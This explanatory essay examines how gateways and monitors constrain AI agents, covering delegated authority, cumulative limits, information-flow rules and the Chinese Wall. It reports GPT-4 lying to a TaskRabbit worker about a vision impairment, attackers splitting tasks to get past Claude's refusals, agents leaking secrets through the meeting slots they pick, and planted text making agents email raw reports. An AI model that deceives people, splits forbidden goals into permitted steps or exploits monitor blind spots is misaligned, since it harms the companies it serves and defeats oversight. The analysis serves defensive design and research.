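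Ordinary errors can also switch the rule off, without any attacker. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports no experiment but describes faults on a production platform that engineers later fixed. When a gateway failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it silently continued with the user's broader general access. Another component reported success even though the session was not tied to a workspace. The engineers changed the system to refuse any request that lacked the narrower scope. A gateway that loses track of a delegation chain should also refuse the request.

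### When the specialist is supposed to have more authority

Companies often use a specialist agent because it is allowed to do things that others are not. Suppose the auditor needs the total of overdue invoices. The reporting agent can calculate it from the finance ledger, but neither the employee nor the records assistant is allowed to read the ledger. The intersection rule therefore blocks a harmless and useful request.

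The intersection rule would also have caused trouble at Tymshare. Customers had no right to write to the statistics file, so the compiler couldn't have recorded statistics while running for them. Hardy's solution is more permissive, because the compiler uses its own authority for its own file and the customer's authority for the file the customer chose.

According to Tallam, agents that inherit the full authority of the person who started the task have far more than they need, but agents limited to their own identities' permissions may be unable to finish the work. Tallam wants each later step to require the person's authority, but not to be allowed on that authority alone. The overdue invoices would still be out of reach under this rule.

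Small mistakes in setting the limits can block legitimate work or let attacks through. When Tran-Truong and colleagues left the permission to transmit out of the initial grant, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. When they added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor was unchanged.

The company could give the employee and the assistant access to the ledger. The request would then go through, but the assistant could also leak the ledger, and it would have this access during all its other work.

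A narrower solution is to define "total of overdue invoices for one month" as a separate action. The employee and the assistant get permission to request that total, and the reporting agent reads the ledger under its own authority to produce it. This resembles Hardy's arrangement. The requester chooses the month but not the query or the destination, so there is little to misuse. However, the reporting agent becomes a trusted component for this action, so someone has to verify that it returns only the total. A short script may be a better choice than a language model, which could follow instructions planted in an invoice. The company also has to define and test each such action in advance, which is practical for a monthly figure but not for new questions.

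For unusual questions, someone with access to the ledger can authorise the specific request, though this causes a delay. The agents can also continue without the missing material, provided they disclose the gap. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, and the agents may not read a restricted memo about one of those liabilities. The agents can provide a partial summary, but if they present it as complete, the analyst could badly misvalue the company.

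### When the intermediary is a person

The records assistant might instead write to a colleague in finance: "The auditor needs the September account file by noon and my attachment won't go through. Could you send it?" The address is internal, the message contains no customer data, and every statement is true. The colleague may email files to the auditor as part of their job. The mail server records the colleague's login, and no token shows that an agent prompted the email.

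The intersection rule doesn't fit people well, even if the company can reconstruct the chain. A manager who acts on a junior employee's suggestion still has a manager's authority, and a company would hardly function otherwise. This is reasonable as long as the manager makes the decision. A person who does what a message requests without deciding for themselves is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, but the mail server can't distinguish a considered decision from an automatic one.

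The best-known example comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, gave the model a task that involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The website's check worked as designed, since a person did solve it.

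The system card describes only one exchange, so the test doesn't show how often such a request succeeds. GPT-4 also relied on the researchers to operate the website, and they found the model ineffective at sustaining and copying itself without help. The worker was doing a paid job and had no employer's data to protect, so the test provides no evidence about whether an employee would break a rule for an agent. Agents have since approached people outside tests, and one pressured a software maintainer.

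### How persuasive is an agent?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, which compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against that of a neutral chat about something else.

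| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

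The fourth experiment is more relevant to whether an AI could get someone to send a file, because it measured an action rather than an opinion about policy. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6-pence increase from professional canvassers.

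That ratio greatly overstates the AI's advantage for a yes-or-no request. A colleague either sends the account file or doesn't, so the better comparison is the share of people who gave anything, which was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

Other differences make it hard to predict what would happen in an office. The participants had chosen to take part, and giving away a few pence broke no rule and risked nobody's job. They talked for a median of ten minutes, whereas a busy colleague may spend only a few seconds on a message. These differences suggest that an agent would have less success with a forbidden request. However, the persuaders were strangers, and a colleague may already trust the records assistant because it has been right many times before. The effect on donations was undetectable about four and a half months later, but even a temporary effect could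 harm a company because the colleague has to agree only once.

The experiments therefore don't show how often employees would comply with an agent's improper request, but they make it unwise to assume that people will resist such a request because it comes as text from a machine.

### People can refuse and investigate

A person has options that Hardy's compiler lacked. The colleague can ask why the attachment failed, call the employee who gave the assistant the task, or refuse. An experienced colleague may also know that the auditor never gets individual accounts. A colleague is therefore a substantial defence against unusual or obviously harmful requests.

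A colleague's review is a weaker safeguard when the request looks normal. The colleague may confirm that the auditor is real, the deadline is noon and the attachment did fail, all of which support sending the file. The only fact against sending it is that a gateway caused the failure by refusing the attachment, and an agent might leave that out without stating anything false. If the agent does state something false, the colleague may not notice. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

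An agent can also ask more than one person, so a refusal that nobody reports blocks only the request to that person. If each of n colleagues would independently agree with probability p, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and 20 colleagues, that is about 64%. But if each of the 20 would independently report the request with probability 20%, the chance of at least one report is about 99%. A report prevents the action only if somebody acts on it before a colleague sends the file.

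### Disclosure, confirmation and a second approver

The company can require every message from an agent to identify its sender as an AI. The gateway should add the label, so that the agent can't omit it or claim to be a person, as GPT-4 did. This takes little effort, but the label probably won't make the message less convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. The label is useful mainly because the company can attach a rule to it, for example that staff must not send customer data on an agent's request without confirmation. The label is lost if a colleague rewrites the request and passes it on.

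The gateway could limit the length and frequency of the messages that agents send to staff. In the policy experiments, such limits made the AI only as persuasive as coached debaters, when it had been more persuasive without them. They would also make agents worse at explaining complicated things, which staff often want them to do.

Confirmation by a second route means the colleague checks the request with the responsible person through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a telephone number from the company directory. The colleague has to ask someone who knows the rule whether this data may leave, because the employee who gave the assistant the task may truthfully confirm having asked for the file to go to the auditor, without knowing that the gateway refused it. Each check takes a few minutes and requires someone to be available, so people would soon skip it if the company demanded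 one for every message. Confirmation makes sense only for actions such as payments, changes to access rights and the release of customer data.

Labels and phone calls still rely on the colleague to follow the procedure. With two-person approval, the mail server holds the email until a second authorised person releases it, whatever the first person believes. If each person would wrongly approve 5% of the time and they decided independently, both would wrongly approve once in 400 cases. Their decisions are unlikely to be fully independent, though, and the rate could stay close to 5% if the second person reads only the assistant's explanation or trusts that the first has checked. The second approver should therefore get the file itself, its destination and the record of the gateway's earlier refusal. How the approval screen presents these will affect the decision. Two-person approval also delays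 legitimate files, so a request made at 11:45 may miss the auditor's noon deadline.

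## Why can permitted steps add up to a forbidden result?

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone who wants to deposit $45,000 in cash without a report could split it into five daily deposits of $9,000. Each deposit would be legal on its own, but splitting the money to avoid the report is a crime called structuring.

US law addresses this problem partly by adding transactions together. The eCFR's *Aggregation*, the current text of a federal regulation, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. For example, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, counts a $5,000 deposit and a $6,000 deposit later the same day as $11,000. The bank must count transactions at all its domestic branches together, and weekend deposits count towards the next business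 day.

The regulation doesn't cover five daily deposits of $9,000, but the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* does. This 1986 law forbids structuring transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules, whether at one bank or several. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

A bank can apply the regulation by adding up amounts, but the structuring law depends on the depositor's purpose. A shop that takes in $9,000 a day can legally make the same five deposits. Investigators can look into a depositor's reasons, but a gateway usually has little information beyond the agent's requests, so it has to rely mainly on rules about totals.

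Structuring is a form of splitting, since each deposit is permitted but the result is not. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the campaign's operators, a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used splitting against its Claude model by dividing their attacks into technical tasks that each looked innocuous.

### Fifty transfers of 900 rows

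Suppose the company lets the records assistant send the auditor samples from a table of 45,000 payments, with the customers' names removed. The gateway allows at most 1,000 rows per transfer, to keep the auditor from getting the whole table. The assistant sends 900 rows, then the next 900, and after 50 transfers the auditor has all 45,000. The gateway checked every transfer and correctly found it within the limit.

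A lower limit wouldn't prevent this. If the gateway allows r rows per transfer, the agent needs 45,000 / r transfers to send the table, which is 45 at the present limit of 1,000 rows and 450 at a limit of 100. An agent may be able to make 450 requests in a few minutes, and the lower limit would make a legitimate sample of 900 rows take nine transfers instead of one. A limit on each transfer restricts the total only if something also restricts the number of transfers.

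If the company's only rule is the limit per transfer, it is missing a cumulative rule, which covers the combined result of several actions. Even a perfect gateway would then have no grounds for refusing any of the 50 transfers. The company has to decide how much the auditor may have in total, for instance 5,000 rows a month.

The company may have written that rule but installed a gateway that checks each request separately and doesn't keep the history the rule requires. To enforce the rule, the gateway has to store the number of rows already sent this month, T, and allow x more only if T + x ≤ 5,000. Five transfers of 900 rows bring T to 4,500, so the gateway blocks the sixth. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on safety checks for agents, uses a similar rule for payments, in which an assistant may never transfer more than a fixed sum to any one recipient in a day. A trusted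 clock has to supply the date, presumably because an agent that could change the date could restart the count.

A cumulative rule can still have gaps. A limit per recipient doesn't stop the assistant from sending 4,500 rows to each of ten people at the audit firm. A monthly limit allows 4,500 rows on 31 October and another 4,500 on 1 November. Two agents whose gateways keep separate totals can together send twice the limit. The banking regulation closes some of these gaps by adding together transactions made on behalf of the same person, across all of a bank's branches. A cumulative rule can also be too strict. If a download fails and the assistant sends the same 900 rows again, the total rises even though the auditor learns nothing new.

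Permitted disclosures can reveal forbidden information when combined. Suppose the assistant may send totals but not individual balances. It reports in one email that the 41 customers in a village hold $812,000 in total, and in another that the 40 who are under 90 hold $800,000. Subtracting the second total from the first gives the oldest customer's balance, $12,000. Counting rows or emails wouldn't detect this. The gateway would need a rule about what the emails disclose together, and would have to keep a record of earlier emails to apply it.

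Some rules can't be checked even with a complete record of what the assistant did. The company might require that the meeting times the assistant offers to outsiders never depend on why a colleague is busy. An offer of eleven o'clock on Tuesday is harmless in itself, but it breaks this rule if the assistant would have offered a different time had the colleague been busy for another reason. The record of a single run can't show that, because it contains only what the assistant did offer.

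### What a monitor of one run can enforce

The standard result on monitors comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which covers monitors that observe the steps of one running program and stop it if it is about to break a rule. This class includes reference monitors and firewalls, but not tools that analyse a program's text to work out all its possible runs, because those tools use information that can't be obtained by observing only one run.

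Schneider showed why such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, the rules whose violation is beyond repair. The reason lies in three limits on the monitor:

1. The monitor observes one run, so the rule must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself. If S is the set of a program's possible runs and p is the test, the program complies when p(σ) is true for every run σ in S.
2. The monitor doesn't know what the program will do next, and the program might end at any moment. If the run breaks the rule at some point, the monitor has to stop it there, even if a later step would have put things right.
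3. The monitor must act at some definite moment, so every run that breaks the rule has to do so after a finite number of steps.

The result works in one direction only. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no monitor that can enforce them.

A monitor in this class can record what has happened so far. Schneider's example is a rule that allows a program to read files and send messages, but not to send a message after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state that permits everything except sending. It needs to record only whether the program has read a file.

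The limit of 5,000 rows is also a safety property, because once the auditor has received row 5,001, no later action can undo that. The monitor just has to store a row count instead of a yes or no. Basin et al. (2012) also class history-dependent access rules as enforceable by such monitors. A gateway that lets the 50 transfers through therefore can't be excused on the grounds that the limit is unenforceable in theory.

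It also makes the repair easier. According to Schneider, several monitors of this type working together enforce all their rules at once, so the company can keep its check on individual transfers unchanged and add a second monitor for the total.

However, the mathematics assumes that the monitor can identify each action it observes. *What Can Be Enforced?* points out that this is less certain with agents, because their gateways may have to rely on fallible judgements, such as whether an email contains personal data. The actions can also carry unlimited amounts of data. If the assistant describes 900 payments in ordinary sentences, a monitor that counts table rows may record that none were transferred.

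### Rules about sets of runs

Schneider found that rules on information flow fall outside the class of rules a monitor can enforce. Whether a program leaks one value through another depends partly on what the second value would be in other possible runs. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, but that rule may also forbid harmless runs or, in the extreme case, forbid the program to run at all.

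In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a general theory of such rules. One of their examples, unrelated to secrecy, is a service contract that requires the average response time over all runs to be less than one second. If one run takes five seconds, nobody can tell from that run alone whether the company has broken the contract, since the other runs may have been fast enough to keep the average below one second.

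An ordinary rule corresponds to a set P of acceptable runs. A system whose possible runs form the set T complies if every one of them is acceptable:

T ⊆ P.

Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set H of acceptable sets of runs. The system complies if its whole set of runs is one of them:

T ∈ H.

Someone can check the first condition one run at a time, but the second requires them to consider the runs together.

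A gateway can make a system break one of these rules by blocking some of the system's behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing every run except those in which the output equals the secret makes the system break the rule. This can't happen with a safety property, because removing some runs never makes the others unacceptable.

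Some hyperproperties are closer to ordinary safety. A rule is k-safety if every violation shows up in at most k partial runs and can't be repaired by continuing those runs or adding others. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1. Noninterference, the rule that secret inputs must not change what an outsider observes, is an example with k = 2. A k-safety rule also remains satisfied when a gateway removes runs.

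Clarkson and Schneider's example for larger values of k resembles splitting. A system stores a secret in k shares, and a person needs all of them to reconstruct it. A run may output a share, but the system must never output all k shares over all its runs. The records assistant could similarly send its 50 transfers in 50 separate sessions. A gateway that restarts its count for each session would detect no violation in any of them.

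The company can fix this by keeping one record for all the assistant's sessions, so the gateway treats them as one long run. This works because the transfers all happened, so a long enough record contains them. The fix doesn't work for the rule about meeting times, because the colleague is busy for only one reason on a given Tuesday, and the run that would expose the violation may never take place.

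Engineers testing software can create the missing run. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety rule on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety rule on k copies of that system running side by side. For example, engineers could give two copies of a scheduling program calendars that differ only in the secret part, then use an ordinary check to compare the outputs. A gateway supervising a single working agent has no second copy to compare it with.

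### The meeting scheduler

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to the checks that companies put around AI agents. In its main example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The times it offers may depend on whether a slot is free, but not on why the user is busy in another slot.

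The example compares two situations in which the user has the same free slots. In one, a busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the other, the same busy slot contains a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both times, the assistant reads the calendar, collects the free slots and sends a proposal for one of them. A recipient who knew the pattern could still infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user had an interview. This is the same kind of leak as when an agent deliberately hides a secret in its choice of meeting time, but it can happen without anyone intending it.

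Pandey and colleagues express the rule as a condition on every pair of runs, t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low(t) is the ordinary inputs, including the task's declared purpose, and hi(t) is the sensitive information that the agent may read. D selects the part of that information that the agent may use for that purpose, in this case which slots are free. The agent's outward message is obs(t), and α keeps the parts of the message that matter to the rule, such as the offered slots and the recipient. If two runs have the same ordinary inputs and the same permitted information, they must also disclose the same information. This relaxes noninterference, because the permitted part of the sensitive information may affect the message.

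Someone has to choose D and α, which can take a lot of judgement in a real workplace. For instance, a polite phrase that varies from one message to the next probably shouldn't count as a disclosure, but a remark that the user is "unfortunately tied up with something important" perhaps should.

The purpose condition is one of five concerns in their model. The others are that the agent keeps to its task, that its output doesn't come from untrusted sources in forbidden ways, that disclosures stay within what the user consented to, and that the agent uses delegated authority only after a fresh check. A monitor that watches a single run can enforce these four if it has enough information, though sometimes only by raising false alarms. The 5,000-row limit falls under consent, which covers the total disclosed as well as each disclosure.

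Systems that track sensitive data don't solve the problem either. They label values such as the word "interview" as sensitive and follow them through the agent's work. The number 11 comes from the list of free slots, so it isn't labeled sensitive. A system could also track whether sensitive data influenced the agent's decisions, but it would reject nearly everything the assistant sent after reading the calendar.

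### Why one run cannot reveal the leak

Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor observes only one run and never raises a false alarm about the purpose condition, it never detects a violation either. For any run t, a system whose only run is t satisfies the condition, because the only pair to compare is t with itself, and a run always agrees with itself on what it discloses. This holds for every run, including the one in which the assistant offers slot 11 because of the interview, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm can't flag any run.

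If every run is compliant by itself, then every alarm about a single run is false by definition, even when the agent is leaking information. Pandey and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on how compliance is defined. Suppose one assistant always offers slot 11, and another offers it only when the user has an interview. Only the second assistant reveals the interview, but on the day of the interview their records can be identical. If the monitor raises an alarm on that record, it wrongly flags the first assistant, and if it doesn't, it misses the second. A more intelligent monitor would face the same choice, because the record doesn't show which assistant produced it.

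The second argument also covers agents that behave randomly, as most agents built on language models do to some extent. For these agents the original condition is too strict. An assistant that tosses a coin between slots 10 and 11 would break it, although the result reveals nothing about the calendar. The appropriate requirement is that the hidden reasons don't change the probability of any disclosure. If Y is the disclosure and H the hidden information, then Y must be independent of H once the inputs and the permitted information are fixed:

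Y ⊥ H | low, D(hi).

Comparing runs helps to test this requirement, but no finite number of runs can prove that it is met. Even if a hundred pairs of runs show no difference, the assistant could still choose slot 11 slightly more often when there is an interview. A larger sample can detect a smaller preference but might miss an even smaller one.

The impossibility result also requires that the agent's purpose leave some choices open, so that two acceptable runs with the same free slots can end in different offers. If the rules always required the earliest free slot, the assistant would have no choice it could use to leak anything, and anyone with access to the calendar could check a single run by looking up that slot.

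None of this applies to the 50 transfers. They actually send the auditor 45,000 rows, and a monitor that adds up the rows can refuse the sixth transfer without a false alarm. A vendor therefore can't use the theorem to explain why its gateway missed ordinary splitting.

### What the judges and agents did

Pandey and colleagues first compared the theorem with the designs of six existing safeguards. They divided their five concerns into eight types of failure and used the published descriptions to work out which types each safeguard could detect. Approving each tool call covered none. Task Shield, which compares each action with the user's task, covered one, RTBAS three and CaMeL five. Fides and SafeFlow, which track labelled data, covered seven each. All six missed the purpose condition. The designers of Fides also note that it doesn't prevent leaks through an agent's decisions.

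Pandey and colleagues credited only Fides and SafeFlow with a cumulative limit on disclosure, so the other four designs would probably miss splitting too. Even those two may have been scored generously, because Pandey and colleagues didn't run any of the six programs. They arranged monitors on a scale in which each level includes everything below it, then gave each design the highest level it could plausibly reach. This matters little for the purpose condition, because the proof covers every monitor of a single run, but the other scores are upper limits on what the products might detect.

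They also wrote a program called AL-Synth, which searches a simplified model of an agent for the shortest violation that passes every individual check. It uses a logic solver and no language model. To find violations of the purpose condition, it runs two copies of the agent side by side, as in Clarkson and Schneider's theorem. On one model, it found the shortest violation in less than a tenth of a second, even with runs of up to twelve steps. Listing all 29,337 violations for runs of seven steps took 118 seconds. AL-Synth agreed with an exhaustive search in all 72 combinations of monitor and failure type, but the comparison covered only models small enough to search exhaustively.

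To test the example outside their own model, Pandey and colleagues built the scheduling assistant in the agent framework LangGraph and added checks on purpose labels, data sources and consent. The checks allowed all three steps in both situations, and the assistant offered slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other. They don't regard this as a flaw in LangGraph. The difference might come from a harmless way of breaking ties, a deliberate choice or a planted instruction, and it's impossible to determine which by checking individual actions.

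The next experiment used nine language models as judges. Each received the two runs of the scheduling example one action at a time and had to allow or block each action. The scenario had ten versions with different slots, reasons and wording, and each judge saw every version three times, for 30 trials per judge. In a harmless comparison case, the assistant offered the same slot in both situations. In a separate test, the same models saw the two runs together.

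| Judge | Blocked an action in the leaking pair | Blocked an action in the harmless pair | Detected the leak when shown both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max and Qwen3-30B (each) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

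Eight of the nine judges never blocked the leaking pair when they saw it one step at a time. The ninth, Kimi, blocked it three times, but it also blocked a harmless action once, so this looks like general caution rather than detection of the leak. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider in 30 of 30 trials, so they weren't approving everything.

Eight judges detected the leak every time they saw both runs. This group differs slightly from the previous eight because it includes Kimi but not Llama. A model needs both runs to detect the leak, but Llama's result shows that having both is not always enough.

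The proof predicts the near-total failure on single steps, and it would be unfair to blame the models for it, because nothing in those steps was wrong. The success on pairs is weaker evidence. Pandey and colleagues do not report how often the judges raised an alarm when they saw two harmless runs together. A judge that objected to any difference between two runs would also have scored 30 out of 30, but it would raise too many false alarms to be practical. The ten scenarios were all variations on one simple example, and the three repetitions measured only whether the judges were consistent.

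In a further test, Pandey and colleagues studied ordinary splitting in working agents. The agents handled a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the user had consented to only a limited total. Each agent ran 60 times without a safeguard, 60 times with a check that each action fitted the declared purpose, and 60 times with a check on the total. The table shows how many runs exceeded the limit.

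| Safeguard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Check of each action against the purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Check on the total disclosed | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The check on purpose made no measurable difference, because each of Qwen's disclosures fit the purpose. The check on the total stopped every violation, as expected, because it was designed to refuse any action that would exceed the limit. It also blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs, though the task was simple. Gemma never exceeded the limit, with or without a safeguard. A company could test its gateway with a model like Gemma, find no violations, and discover the missing rule only after changing models.

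Pandey and colleagues also tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 would leak the reason for a busy slot. They kept the free slots the same, varied the hidden reason, and found no leak in 80 runs. With 95% confidence, that puts the violation rate below 3.7% per run for this task and model. By their own argument, a sample of that size can't rule out a slight preference for one slot.

Their first analysis reported a statistically significant leak, which persisted when they repeated the analysis with different random settings. When they read the messages, they found that Claude had offered identical slots in both conditions. The analysis program had counted a word whose phrasing happened to differ. The choice of α matters because a difference in wording is easy to measure but may have nothing to do with the secret.

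The evidence on agents is thin because the tasks were synthetic, the tests of agent behaviour covered only two or three models, and the nine judges only reviewed prepared actions. Nobody has measured how often agents break the purpose condition in ordinary office work with many tools. Pandey and colleagues name that measurement as the next step.

### Comparing runs or removing the choice

Pandey and colleagues describe three options for a company that wants to detect violations of the purpose condition. The simplest is to accept false alarms: the gateway could hold every proposal that the assistant makes after reading the reasons in a calendar, and ask a person to review it. But a scheduling assistant reads calendars all day, so this would hold nearly all its work. The reviewer would also see only one run, and could tell no better than the gateway whether the reason had influenced the offer.

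The company can instead audit the agent in advance, as Pandey and colleagues did with Claude. It would prepare calendars with the same free slots but different reasons, run the agent many times on each, and compare the offers. The audit doesn't interfere with the agent while it works, but it doesn't stop later leaks either, and the company has to repeat it whenever it changes the model.

It can also compare runs while the agent works. For example, a second copy of the assistant could receive the same calendar with the reasons altered, and the gateway could release the offer only if both copies chose the same slot. This roughly doubles the computation needed to run the model. The copies may also disagree by chance, so the gateway would hold some harmless offers.

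Prevention may be easier than detection. If the part of the agent that writes the offer receives only a list of free slots, the reasons people are busy can't influence the offer, and the gateway has nothing to detect. According to Pandey and colleagues, this requires one extra run of the agent and gives up whatever use the hidden information would have had. For example, an assistant that doesn't know why people are busy can't suggest moving an unimportant meeting so that the whole team can meet.

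The company could also let the assistant keep all the information but remove its choice of slot by requiring it to offer the earliest one that everyone has free. A gateway with access to the calendar can check whether a single run follows this rule, without false alarms. But if the earliest free slot is eight o'clock on Monday morning, the assistant would have to offer it even if everyone would prefer Tuesday afternoon.

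## Can a record of earlier steps catch what single checks miss?

A gateway that keeps a running total can refuse the sixth transfer of 900 rows. A similar check stopped every violation in Pandey and colleagues' calendar test. But the records assistant can also reach a forbidden result in ways a total doesn't reveal, so the gateway has to store more than totals.

| What the gateway stores | What it can then refuse |
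|---|---|
| Totals | A transfer that takes the auditor past 5,000 rows in a month |
| The origin of each file | An attachment with a harmless name that the assistant built from customer records |
| Who has received what | A total that reveals one customer's balance when combined with last week's total |
| Earlier sessions | A transfer that exceeds the limit only when added to those of previous sessions |

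### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms had rules that depend on a person's earlier actions long before anyone built agents. Their analysts learn confidential information about the companies they advise, so an analyst who has read one oil company's plans must not advise its competitor. The firms call this barrier a Chinese Wall. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned it into a rule that a computer can enforce.

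They sort files by company and put competing companies into the same conflict class. A user may open a file if they have already opened files about that company, or have opened nothing about any company in its class. Suppose the files cover Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open the bank's but not Oil Company B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the rule would have blocked Oil Company A's files instead.

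The computer therefore has to store which files each user has opened. Brewer and Nash use a table N, in which N(u, r) is true if user u has opened file r. A fixed list of permissions can't replace this table because it doesn't show what anyone has read. In one of their examples, an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over a client. The colleague may do so only if they haven't read the files of one of the client's competitors.

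Each row of the table must belong to a person. If rows belonged to programs, a user could read two competitors' files by opening them in different programs. An agent's gateway has the same problem if it starts a new record for each session.

Two people can also pass information around the wall without breaking the reading rule. Suppose one analyst is allowed to read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into one of Bank A's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's files only if the user can't read confidential information about any other company.

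In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) objected that the writing rule makes the system almost useless, because anyone who has read the files of two companies can no longer write anything. Sandhu proposed applying the writing rule to each running program and the reading rule to the person. An analyst could then work for the bank in one program and for the oil company in another, with each program confined to one company's files. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) also found the writing rule very restrictive, and proposed updating the conflicts between companies as information moves, which adds walls where a copy has created a new risk.

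Sandhu's solution would suit agents fairly well. A company could start a separate copy of an agent for each client, with its own memory and files. But the copies couldn't compare clients, which may be what the user wants. Brewer and Nash allow comparisons through sanitised files, which disguise the companies they describe and which everyone may read. They assume that effective disguise is possible and don't address how to achieve it.

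The wall also makes staff less interchangeable. If five analysts each cover a different competing car maker but have all read about the same oil company, none of them may open a competing oil company's files.

### Quotas and origins in Agenra

A table of who has opened what doesn't record how often an agent has used a permission or how it produced a file. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing rules about both and a gateway that enforces them.

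In the paper's main example, an agent has to extract the public fields from a private report, look up Alice's address in a directory and email her the result once. An attacker may plant text to make the agent send the whole report, use another address or send the email again. For each call it allows, the gateway records the call's place in the sequence, the earlier results the call used and whether its result is confidential. The gateway also stores the address the directory returned and how much of each permission the agent has used.

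When the agent combines several results, the new result gets the strictest of their labels. A file that merges public text with the private report is therefore confidential, and the gateway won't let the agent email it. Only the extraction tool may lower a label.

The rules can also require that an email's text come from the extraction tool, in which case identical text from another tool doesn't satisfy them. The agent can't misreport the text's origin, because it refers to stored results by identifier and the gateway retrieves them itself. Another rule can require a review between reading a report and sending it, though Shivakumar and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the reviewer saw everything that went into the email.

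The permission to send has a quota of one attempt. The gateway counts the attempt before the mail tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool reports a failure, because the email may have gone out anyway. If the email wasn't sent, Alice gets no email until someone grants another attempt.

When permissions have quotas, widening one can block actions that the old policy allowed. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. The gateway searches its permissions in order, and the permission for B comes first. An administrator then widens that permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission. Its next request, to delete B, fails because only the permission for A is left. The agent could, however, delete A a second time, which the old policy forbade.

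Agenra can check a proposed policy change for this problem. If it certifies the change, every sequence of calls, of any length, that the old policy allowed is still allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues verified the underlying proofs with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. They also tested Agenra on 51 policy changes they had written, and it certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real change, in which an open-source app builder raised an agent's quota of free messages from five to ten.

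A certified change can still be unsafe. Raising the quota for Alice's email from one to two breaks no existing workflow, so Agenra certifies it, and the agent can then send a second email if a reviewer approves it. To find such cases, Agenra can search all possible workflows up to a given length. In the report example, searching up to six events took less than a second, but searching up to eight took more than two and a half minutes, so the method is too slow for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

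Other proofs about what the gateway lets out show that no permission exceeds its quota and that every email subject to an origin rule has the required origin. For a restricted class of policies, they also show that no email contains material from a confidential source unless that material has passed through a trusted tool such as the extractor. All this assumes that the company labels its sources correctly, that tools declare everything they read, and that calls run one at a time. The extractor must also remove the secrets, and the proofs don't cover leaks through timing.

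The trials with live agents provide less support than the proofs. Without a guard, planted text got a Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Agenra prevented all of these, but so did a simpler guard that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote by hand for the task. With or without a guard, the attacks kept Qwen from finishing 15 of its 20 tasks and Hermes from finishing 10.

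### When the record starts afresh

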